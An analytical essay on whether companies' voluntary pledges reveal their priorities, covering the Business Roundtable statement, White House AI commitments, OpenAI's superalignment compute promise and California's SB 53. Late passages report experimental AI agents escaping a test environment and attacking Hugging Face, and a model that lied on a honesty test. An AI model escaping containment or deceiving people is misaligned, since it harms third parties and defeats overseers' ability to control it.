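A sincere promise based on an accurate view of the facts can also fail because the person who has to keep it wants something different by then. Suppose a company's leaders count anything that isn't immediate at half its value. They promise to withhold a dangerous model in two years' time. Withholding it would cost 100 in sales and later prevent harm they value at 150. Today both are in the future, so the leaders compare 50 with 75 and intend to keep the promise. When the model is ready, the lost sales are immediate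 and count in full, but the harm is still in the future. The leaders now compare 100 with 75 and release the model. New leaders with different aims could also break the promise.

Offering leaders a way to make their promise enforceable would help distinguish these cases. A liar has a reason to refuse. Leaders who fear that they or their successors will be tempted to break the promise have a reason to accept, because the arrangement protects what they want now. Leaders who have deceived themselves may see no need for it, but should not object much if it places little burden on them. A company may also refuse for other reasons, such as a badly drafted contract, so its counter-offer is informative too.

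### Promises about models that do not exist yet

Suppose an AI company promises to withhold any future model that crosses a danger threshold. The promise immediately brings it benefits worth 20 in recruits, goodwill and lighter regulation. There is a 30% chance that a model will cross the threshold. If one does, an insincere company will release it anyway, because it gains 100 from the release and loses 40 by breaking the promise. Its expected loss from promising is 30% of 40, or 12, so promising leaves it 8 better off. A sincere company would have withheld the model anyway, so it gains the full 20. Both kinds of company therefore make the promise, and outsiders can't use it to tell which are sincere.

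The expected loss must exceed 20 to deter the insincere company, so the loss from breaking the promise must exceed 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67. The required loss is higher if outsiders may not notice the breach, and lower if the model is more likely to cross the threshold.

| Chance that a model crosses the threshold | Penalty needed if outsiders are sure to notice | Penalty needed if they have an even chance of noticing |
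|---|---|---|
| 10% | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |
| 30% | 67 | 133 |
| 60% | 33 | 67 |
| 90% | 22 | 44 |

At 10%, even a huge penalty can't separate the two companies. If the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the 100 the release is worth, an insincere company would rather keep the promise and give up the 100. But a 10% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of only 10, less than the 20 it gains by promising, so it would still promise. The promise would then change what the company does without revealing whether it is sincere.

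For the same reward, then, a promise is more informative when the company is likely to have to act on it. A pledge about a model that is almost finished and doing well on dangerous tasks deserves more weight than one about a system that may be years away. The penalty also has to be larger when the threshold is further off. If the threshold is three years away and the company values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's, the penalty in the 30% case has to rise from 67 to about 91.

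However, the company may know the true chance when outsiders don't. As in Fearon's account, it then has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. It can promise at almost no risk if early tests suggest that its next model will stay safely below the threshold, but if they suggest the opposite, it has a reason to reword its policy before anyone else sees the results. A revision shortly before a major release therefore deserves more suspicion than the same revision a year earlier.

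Pressure can also turn such a promise into a bad sign. Suppose writing and administering the policy costs 6. A sincere company that the public already trusts might gain only 5 from promising, so it stays silent. An insincere company under attack gains 20, expects to lose 12 and pays the 6, so it is still 2 better off. A sincere company under attack would promise too, so whether a promise is a bad sign depends on how many sincere companies the public already trusts. When a technology is new, few companies have had time to earn that trust. Most pre-release promises by AI companies are therefore more likely to be uninformative than to count against the company, unless the promise follows a scandal the company caused.

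### What critics can do with a promise

Even a promise made to deflect pressure gives critics a standard to hold the company to. Kim (2026) defends public promises on this ground in *AI Safety Rhetoric*, arguing that "No one can later invoke a commitment that was never made." A company's public language may bind it, but it may instead shield the company from blame while leaving it free to act. Kim recommends setting aside what companies intend and asking whether their public language later constrains them.

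For example, shareholders used the Business Roundtable pledge to submit more than 40 proposals on how companies should carry it out. The companies opposed every one, and most said explicitly, in documents for shareholders or letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission, that the pledge required no change in how they treated workers, customers and communities. The shareholders lost, but they got a clear answer to a question the pledge had left vague. Both sides would have had less reason to address that question without the pledge.

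Critics can hold an organisation to a promise only if it is specific enough. Kim worries about statements that spread responsibility so widely that nobody can later assign it, and thinks an openly restrictive company may be easier to challenge than one that speaks warmly of the public benefit. If a company says "We will work with society to manage the risks" and the risks go unmanaged, critics can't tell from the promise who failed, as they could if the company had promised that a particular officer would publish test results before each launch.

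A pledge can also displace a better standard by persuading legislators to wait. Critics can then quote the pledge, but they have no law that a court could enforce. Sometimes they get both, as under California's law, which may give legal force to a safety framework that a company first wrote to quieten its critics. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in the next version.

### Four explanations of a broken promise

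When an organisation breaks a promise, critics tend to say it lied, and the organisation tends to say circumstances changed. It may also have deceived itself, or never made the firm promise people thought they heard. These explanations lead to different expectations about its next promise, and outsiders can look for evidence that favours one over another.

| Explanation | Facts that would favour it |
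|---|---|
| **Lie:** the organisation never meant to keep the promise | Plans or budgets from before the promise assume a breach; executives privately tell investors something different; the organisation resists any attempt to make the promise enforceable |
| **Self-deception:** its leaders believed the promise because belief was useful | Leaders say the same things in private as in public; they avoid tests and advisers likely to bring bad news; internal forecasts improve when the organisation needs money or recruits |
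| **Changed circumstances:** it meant to keep the promise, but its situation or leadership changed | Outsiders can date the change and see that it came after the promise; the organisation had already made sacrifices to keep its word; it announces the new policy before acting on it |
| **Never a firm promise:** the audience heard more than the organisation had said | The original text contains conditions, a right to revise or words such as "aim to"; the organisation explained these limits at the time, including to staff and recruits |

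Changed circumstances are the easiest excuse to abuse. If a company promises to stop when a model becomes dangerous, it can't use the arrival of a dangerous model as an excuse to break the promise, because that is the situation the promise was for. Competition is also a poor excuse if the company already had strong rivals when it made the promise. The sudden loss of most of its funding might be a better excuse.

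Anthropic's description of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "living document" supports the view that parts of it were never firm promises, but the assurances Habryka heard from employees suggest that they were. The employees may have misunderstood the policy, leaders may have encouraged a stronger reading than the text allowed, or both. Internal messages from when the company adopted the policy would be better evidence than anything either side says now. After a promise fails, the company has a reason to stress its conditions, and critics have a reason to overlook them.

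## Do organisations that pledge behave differently?

If pledges reveal priorities, organisations that make them should behave differently from similar organisations that don't. This difference may arise because organisations that are already careful are more likely to pledge, or because pledging changes how they behave. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need records of both groups from before and after the pledge.

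Suppose 20% of the firms that signed a pledge broke labour law in the year before signing, and 15% in the year after. Among similar firms that didn't sign, the figures were 30% and 25%. The signatories were 10 points better before they signed, so the pledge attracted more careful firms. It had no visible effect, because both groups improved by 5 points. A researcher who looked only at the signatories would have credited the pledge with their whole improvement.

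### Who signed the Business Roundtable's statement

The Business Roundtable is an association of chief executives of large American companies. From 1997 its official position was that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders. On August 19, 2019, it published a new statement, in which 181 chief executives promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well. Much of the press described this as a turning point, but Luigi Zingales, a business professor quoted by Fortune (2021), called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite".

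The G&A Institute, which analyses companies' sustainability reports, counted 181 signatories among the Roundtable's 193 members that November. Suppose that about half the members were sincere, and that all 12 who didn't sign were insincere. Then 96 of the 181 signatories, or 53%, were sincere, so an outsider who already knew that a company was a member would have learned almost nothing about its sincerity from its signature. Because almost every member signed, studies that compare signatories with other firms are mostly comparing members with non-members, and the two groups may have differed long before 2019.

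### Legal violations and lobbying

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other listed firms in 2018, the last full year before the statement, and 2020, the first full year after it. The signatories were unusually large, so the study gave more weight to other firms that resembled them, which made the two groups match on market value, profitability, growth, debt and several other financial measures. It also adjusted for differences between industries.

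The violation records came from a database of penalties above $5,000 imposed by more than 50 federal agencies. In the table, the gaps between the two groups are the researchers' estimates, and the approximate rates are calculated from those gaps and the two groups' combined average.

| Firms with at least one violation in a year | Signatories | Similar firms | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
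| Any federal violation | about 65% | about 44% | 21.2 |
| Labour violation | about 45% | about 31% | 14.3 |
| Environmental violation | about 25% | about 14% | 10.8 |

The signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue than their peers, received more government subsidies, and more often opposed shareholder proposals that a leading adviser to investors had supported. Their profit margins and stock returns were no better, so they weren't sacrificing workers to enrich shareholders either.

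Size alone probably does not explain the gap. Firms with more workplaces have more chances to be fined, and matching on market value may not fully correct for this, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal found similar results when they matched firms on assets or number of employees instead. Many of the violations were small, however. The median penalty for a workplace safety offence was under $10,000, and the researchers found no significant difference in major settlements over pay or discrimination. The signatories therefore look somewhat worse at obeying everyday rules, but this doesn't show that they were the worst employers in the country.

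The lobbying figures need more caution. Signatories spent an estimated 4.4 times as much as similar firms, but that estimate counts every firm without a lobbying record as having spent nothing. Among firms that did lobby, the gap was much smaller. Some gap is also to be expected, because companies that care a lot about Washington are more likely to join an association that lobbies there. The gap fits the theory that signatories wanted to prevent regulation, but they would probably have lobbied just as much if the Roundtable had never published its statement.

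None of these gaps shrank in a way that suggests the pledge worked. Signatories' violations didn't fall relative to their peers', whether the researchers compared 2018 with 2020 or 2017–18 with 2020–21. Their total emissions fell somewhat, but emissions per dollar of revenue did not, so they may just have produced less. Two years is a short time for a large company to change how it treats its staff, and the pandemic disrupted both years. Raghunandan and Rajgopal acknowledge that improvements could come later.

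The researchers also compared the original signatories with companies that signed later. A company that signed on the first day couldn't know how investors would react, whereas one that signed in 2021 could see that little had happened to the others. On the signalling view, the early signatories should have been more sincere because they took a greater risk. But they had worse records than their peers, while the late signatories' records were no different from those of their peers. This fits the deception view better, because companies with poor records had more criticism to deflect. However, only 40 late signatories had usable data, too few to rule out a real difference between them and their peers.

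### What the signatories' own documents show

A company that meant to change course would normally ask its board first. For *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted 173 companies to find out who had approved the decision to sign the statement. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had decided without a board vote. Two companies volunteered that signing affirmed what they were already doing.

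Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) extended their review of company documents to the two years after the statement in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*. Of 128 listed signatories, 105 updated their governance guidelines, but only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement but kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests that did not mention other stakeholders.

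Companies commonly paid directors partly in stock, and Bebchuk and Tallarita found none that tied any of directors' pay to how the company treated workers, customers or communities. Directors paid this way can still treat workers well, but they have no financial reason to when it would lower the share price.

The wording of the guidelines is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost 70% of the listed signatories are incorporated in Delaware, where courts expect directors to manage a company for its shareholders. A sincere chief executive of one of these companies could treat workers better without changing the guidelines, and lawyers might have said not to change them. Executive pay is better evidence, because nothing in the guidelines stops a board from adding a target for workplace injuries to its stock awards.

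### The reply that nothing needed to change

Defenders of the signatories say that critics misread the statement. Morrison (2020), in *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose*, pointed out that only about 27% of signatories had answered the question about board approval, and that the rest might have answered differently. But Morrison mainly argued that boards had had nothing to approve. The Roundtable had explained that its members wanted to correct the 1997 wording because they felt it no longer matched how they ran their companies, and it said that it did not support "radical changes to corporate governance structures".

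The companies took the same position when they opposed shareholders' proposals to carry out the pledge. Of the 26 companies that received such a proposal, 17 replied that they already followed the statement's principles. Apple told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its chief executive's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy". Citigroup described the statement as a record of its current practices.

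These replies came from companies trying to defeat a proposal. Many were asking the regulator to let them leave it off the ballot, and having already done what shareholders want is a good argument for that. A company that did plan to treat its workers better might have said the same thing to avoid a vote. The replies are still informative because none of the 26 companies accepted that the statement required any change, and at least a few could have done so without much risk if they had changes to announce.

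If the reply is right, the statement was a claim about how the companies already behaved, which outsiders can check. The claim fails on labour and environmental violations, where the signatories had worse records than similar firms. A signatory could answer that it pays well and trains its staff, and that a few safety fines don't refute this. The statement can't settle the argument because it sets no targets for wages, injuries or emissions.

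Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, offer a better defence. They agree with the critics that the statement doesn't reject putting shareholders first. In their view, chief executives who sign it tell investors that they believe treating workers and communities well makes money in the long run. Signing also shows how they will choose between two plans that look equally profitable. They argue that signing is a credible signal because executives who later act against the statement risk public shaming, and those who never meant it are more likely to do so.

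This would make the signature evidence of a chief executive's beliefs, but not of the company's priorities, which concern what it gives up when two aims conflict. A company that raises wages because it expects to profit isn't giving anything up. Signing may also carry little risk of being shamed. Critics would have to show that a company acted against the statement, and the company could answer almost any accusation by saying that it was serving everyone's long-term interests.

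### Why other researchers found the opposite

Dammann and Lawrence also found that signatories behaved differently. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia. Refinitiv, which rates companies on environmental and social matters, also gave them higher scores for their treatment of employees and communities, emissions and human rights. Signing predicted further improvement in the scores for employees and communities.

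JUST Capital's *Here's How the Business Roundtable Stacks Up on Serving its Stakeholders* reports a similar result using a different set of ratings of large American companies. Signatories scored 22% better than the comparison group on treatment of workers, 20% better on communities and 13% better on the environment, but only 1% better on customers. These figures overstate the signatories' lead because JUST Capital removed its 100 top-ranked firms from the comparison group but not from the signatories.

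Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher Refinitiv scores among signatories, which they attribute to what the scores measure. Earlier research, including their own, found that such ratings rise with the amount a company publishes about its environmental and social policies and have little to do with its violations or emissions. Large companies with big communications departments publish a lot, and 85% of the signatories issued a sustainability report. If that explanation is right, the higher scores reflect how signatories report their conduct, and one would expect companies that sign public statements to do this well.

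Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories' scores for employees and communities kept improving afterwards, while Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the signatories' overall lead narrowed. Unlike Dammann and Lawrence, they used a single combined score and weighted their comparison firms to resemble the signatories. A result that depends on such choices isn't strong evidence of an effect in either direction.

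Research on the pandemic was similarly divided. JUST Capital found that signatories were 1.7 times as likely as their peers to disclose cash donations to relief efforts. A researcher interviewed by Good Morning America said that signatories had protected staff and communities no better than other large American and European companies, and in some areas had done worse. The Business Roundtable itself reported that 95% of companies in an internal survey offered help with tuition fees, but it gave no figure for non-signatories, so it is unclear whether this was unusual.

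The decision to leave Russia is the best evidence in the signatories' favour, because journalists could check it and it meant abandoning a market. But it came about two and a half years after the statement, signatories differed only slightly from other companies, and well-known companies were under particular pressure to leave. The evidence would be more persuasive if signatories had left earlier than equally famous companies with equally large Russian sales.

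Investors don't seem to have expected much sacrifice. Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories' shares rose relative to others on the day of the statement, though they warn that this may be due to chance. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no unusual price movement or trading in the first few days after it. If shareholders had believed that companies would now put workers ahead of them, some would probably have sold.

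### Sixteen AI companies and the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects including red-teaming, sharing information about dangers and protecting model weights. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Many of the promises were made before the models they covered were released, because the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

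In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their original wording. They searched each company's own publications up to December 31, 2024, and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence. The average score was 52% in the published version of the paper (53% in another), and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

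| Examples of what companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 companies met this |
| Share information with government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic met this |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Only Google and Inflection met this |
| Help citizens understand the technology | No company met this |
| Protect model weights (three questions) | Average of 17%; 11 companies scored zero |

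Companies did best on promises that matched their commercial interests. Every developer wants customers to know what its model can do, so describing the model's capabilities would have been easy even without a commitment. Teaching the public about a technology's limits doesn't attract customers, and no company earned the point for doing so.

Some scores may be too low because they count only what companies disclosed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and describing how they guard their model weights could help thieves. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies received the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some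 abuse from detection.

The vagueness of the commitments added to the problem. Two of the researchers independently scored whether each company had shown that it kept its word, using the same text and documents. Before discussing their scores, they disagreed on 117 of the 480, about a quarter. An ordinary customer or legislator has little chance of judging the companies more reliably.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. This looks like selection, with the keenest companies signing first, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better. But by the time the researchers scored them, six of the seven July companies also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps leading AI developers follow voluntary commitments. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below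 the September average. Signing early may therefore matter less than being a large developer with staff to write safety reports and support from an industry body.

This evidence can't show whether the commitments changed anything. All sixteen companies signed, so the study has no comparison group, and it has no scores from before July 2023. A company that scored 70% might have scored the same without signing. A better study would apply the same 30 questions to documents from before the commitments and to comparable developers that never signed. If signatories had risen from 30% to 52% while the others rose from 30% to 35%, the extra 17 points would be some evidence of an effect, although companies might also have signed because they already planned to improve.

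The scores are also nearly two years old. They predate California's requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks, so a higher score today might be due to the law rather than the commitments. The commitments included no system for monitoring whether companies kept them, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones require each company to report what it did, perhaps after six months.

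### What inspection and expulsion would add

After the deadly 1984 accident at Bhopal, India, the American chemical industry's trade association created a code called Responsible Care and required members to adopt it. According to *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, the programme was one of the most ambitious of its time, but at first it had no effective outside inspection and no way to punish members that ignored the code.

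Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and observed that these codes have emerged only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy. Comparing those industries with others would therefore make a code look like a sign of danger, even if it made its members safer. A fair test has to compare members with non-members in the same industry.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three reasons why industry codes may fail. Careless firms may be especially keen to join (adverse selection), members may stop making an effort after joining (moral hazard), and some firms may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it (free riding). Inspection and expulsion can help with the first two, though how they help depends on what the code demands.

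Suppose membership earns a firm goodwill worth 10 a year. Careful firms already do what the code requires, so they join. Without inspection, a careless firm also joins, ignores the code and gains the full 10. Now suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a member that ignores the code. An expelled firm loses the goodwill and suffers bad publicity that costs it 20. A careless firm that joins and ignores the code is then equally likely to gain 10 or lose 20, an expected loss of 5.

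| | Following the code would cost a careless firm 15 | Following the code would cost a careless firm 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | It joins and ignores the code | It joins and ignores the code |
| **Inspection and expulsion** | It stays out | It joins and follows the code |

When the code is expensive to follow, inspection deters careless firms from joining, so outsiders can use membership to identify careful ones. When the code is cheaper, inspection changes behaviour, because careless firms join and improve. Membership is then weaker evidence of a firm's character but stronger evidence of its conduct. A regulator might prefer the cheaper code, while an outsider who wants to know which firms would make large sacrifices would prefer the expensive one.

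Neither the Roundtable statement nor the White House commitments provided for inspection or expulsion, so both belong in the top row, as do many investor pledges. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a study by Kim and Yoon, who found that signing the United Nations' principles for responsible investment did not change how fund managers behaved.

Questioning may make companies' statements more informative, even without formal inspection. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also cite Chava, Du and Malakar, who found that companies that discussed environmental topics on earnings calls later released fewer toxic chemicals, and those that discussed social topics later received better reviews from their employees. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that these discussions predicted conduct better than the Roundtable statement did partly because executives on the calls are often answering analysts' questions and so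 have less freedom to choose flattering subjects. Analysts can also repeat a question the next quarter.

The evidence therefore counts against the idea that companies that sign general pledges with no checks already behave better than others. Companies that signed the Roundtable statement did not have better legal records, and the early signatories' records were worse. Early signatories of the White House pledge did disclose more than other AI companies, but this may be because of their size and position in the industry. Nobody has shown that either pledge changed what companies did, though researchers looked at only two years after the Roundtable statement and had no way to test the effect of the White House pledge. An outsider who sees a company sign a similar pledge should barely change their estimate of its priorities. They should change it more if the company agrees to inspections and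 to expulsion if it fails, particularly if a careless rival has refused the same terms.

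## Does breaking a pledge cost anything?

Signing a pledge may reveal little about a company, but the company might still keep the pledge if breaking it brought a large penalty. The reputation view depends on that penalty. In the earlier example, a company that broke a promise lost 15 a year, but that figure was only an illustration. The best place to look for real penalties is among many companies that made similar promises due on the same date.

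### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting carbon emissions ended in 2020. Of these firms, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The targets of the other 320, almost a third, disappeared. Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

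Nobody knows how many of the 320 firms would have passed, so the failure rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 8% (if all of them would have) to 39% (if none would have). The true figure is probably nearer 39%, because a firm that has met a target has an obvious reason to announce it. The pandemic cut travel and production in 2020, which made many targets easier to reach.

The press covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets. In a summary of their working paper for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the researchers suggest that journalists mostly relied on firms' own disclosures about their performance and seldom checked independently. A firm that admits failure therefore runs a greater risk of bad publicity than one that stops mentioning its target, though outsiders should think worse of the silent firm.

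Jiang and colleagues then looked for other penalties and found no significant change in a firm's share price, trading volume, tone of press coverage, environmental ratings or number of environmental proposals from shareholders after it missed its target. Yet the tone of coverage and the environmental ratings had improved significantly when firms first announced these targets.

The gap between the reward for announcing a target and the penalty for missing one may be smaller than it looks. Many more firms announced targets than openly missed them, so a modest penalty would be harder to detect than a modest reward. Investors may also have expected the failures, since many firms publish their emissions every year. And a rating agency that gives points for having a target will raise a firm's score when the firm announces one, whether or not the firm later meets it. Still, a firm that wanted only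 the reward would have found little in this record to deter it.

The chance of exposure matters as much as the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, breaking a promise earned the company 100 but cost it 135 once outsiders knew. If outsiders noticed only three breaches in 88, the expected loss would fall from 135 to less than 5, and the company would break its promise.

Boards are more likely to dismiss chief executives who break promises about financial results, but those failures usually cost investors money. Missing an emissions target mostly harms people other than the firm's owners, and may even save the owners money.

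### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Journalists watch the leading AI companies much more closely than they watch a manufacturer's old carbon target, so an AI company's broken promise is more likely to become public. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", or how people can control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised this research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being processing power. The company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

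Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%.

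Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company answered that it had always meant the 20% for safety work throughout the company, not just one team. Altman repeated in August that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

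This answer made the promise easier to keep, because "safety efforts" could include the filters that a commercial chatbot needs anyway, whereas the 2023 announcement had reserved the computing power for controlling superintelligence. The original promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It had then promised the research 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI's supply had grown to 500 units a year by the third year, those 5 would have been 1% of the total.

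OpenAI still had three years left to deliver when it dissolved the team. The claim that it was falling far short comes from anonymous sources and from Leike, who had just left in frustration. But OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much computing power the team had received, and that figure would not have helped a rival copy its models.

The clearest penalty was the loss of staff. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, so a competitor gained one of the field's best-known safety researchers. Sutskever's departure is weaker evidence, because he had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. Resignation is also a flawed punishment, because it removes someone who might have objected to the next broken promise.

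Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024, after Vox reported on them. Terms like these make outsiders less likely to hear about a broken promise from the staff who discovered it.

Investors showed no sign of penalising OpenAI, which raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, up from about $86 billion early that year. It might have been worth more if it had kept its safety leaders, but a penalty that small beside its growth would not have deterred it from breaking a pledge.

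### Google's late safety report

Google's case concerns a promise that was easier to keep. Under the White House commitments of July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to give the results of safety tests, including those for dangerous abilities. In Seoul in 2024, Google and the other signatories also promised to be open about how they were carrying out their safety frameworks.

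Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without publishing a safety report. Within days, anyone could use it for free. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a six-page report, which critics found too thin to judge the model by, and it gave more detail later.

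The White House text applies to public releases and makes no exception for experimental ones, so this part of Google's defence is weak. A model that anyone can use for free is public in any ordinary sense. Google has a better argument about timing, because the text sets no deadline. A company could publish a report months after launch and still claim to have kept its word, although by then the report would not help anyone deciding whether to use the model.

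That June, campaigners protested outside the London offices of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Nobody imposed a fine, and no American law then required the report.

The criticism doesn't seem to have changed Google's habits much. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked for the new risk tests that Google's framework requires after a material increase in performance. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google first pointed to its tests of the older model, then said it had run additional ones. A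 week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which suggested to the Midas Project that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

Wording as loose as Google's makes a breach hard to prove, but a company that breaks a precise promise may also face no penalty. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher mentions no consequence for the company, although anyone could compare the two numbers.

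### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Consumer law can make a company legally responsible for a voluntary statement. Even if a company doesn't have to say anything about safety, it must not mislead customers if it chooses to. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, so an executive's sincere belief in a false assurance is not a defence.

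The Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled in 2012 without a fine but accepted a binding order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating that order. The second breach led to a payment because the company's promise was by then also a legal order.

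California is trying something similar with OpenAI. Its attorney general had already issued an advisory reminding AI developers that the state's existing consumer-protection rules apply to them. On November 16, 2026, the attorney general sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, failed to follow its internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

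OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI also pointed to stronger safeguards and the detailed reports it had published since July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

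The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total can be large, because a court may count each misleading item of marketing as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

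Much of the suit concerns what OpenAI said about how it was already testing its models, and a court can compare those statements with logs and emails from the same period. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued OpenAI over a product already on sale, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

### California's law on safety frameworks

Senate Bill 53 comes closer to enforcing promises about future models. California's governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including help with making weapons, serious cyberattacks and AI that evades human control. Developers must report the most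 dangerous incidents within 24 hours and other serious ones within 15 days.

The law also bars a developer from making misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework (Fortune, 2026). Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

The law largely lets companies decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law "basically" requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. According to Gallagher, the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for the law defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Under its own framework, OpenAI can make updates as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

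The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size, and Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's valuation at the time of $730 billion. But whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company would save by breaking its promise. Publishing the results of tests it has already run costs a company very little, so even a $1 million fine could be enough to persuade it to publish. Holding back a major model could cost hundreds of times the fine. OpenAI said in August that stronger security for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and no company would accept that just to avoid a $1 million fine.

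### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

The Midas Project has tested the law by publicly accusing companies of breaking it. Its first complaint against OpenAI, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability, and the Midas Project said this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" but replied that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

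*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader accusation that the Midas Project made in September. OpenAI's framework for the California law sorts models into risk tiers from one to three. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not assigned a tier to any major model since publishing the framework in May, including the newly released GPT-6 Astra. It said OpenAI had also published no assessment of "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI's own agents had escaped during testing two months earlier.

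OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for hacking. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no category for loss of control.

The missing tiers alone may not breach OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, though its wording supports arguments on both sides. The framework does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. Under it, OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Most of the loss-of-control tiers are labelled "exploratory", and there are none for harmful manipulation, another of the framework's four categories.

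The missing loss-of-control assessment is harder to explain. The framework says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, records the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model, and publishes details when a model launches. OpenAI could answer that its system cards cover part of this danger under other headings. For example, the older framework tracks whether a model can improve AI systems by itself, and the newer one lists self-improvement among the causes of loss of control. But readers could not learn from self-improvement tests how likely OpenAI thought it was to lose control of Astra.

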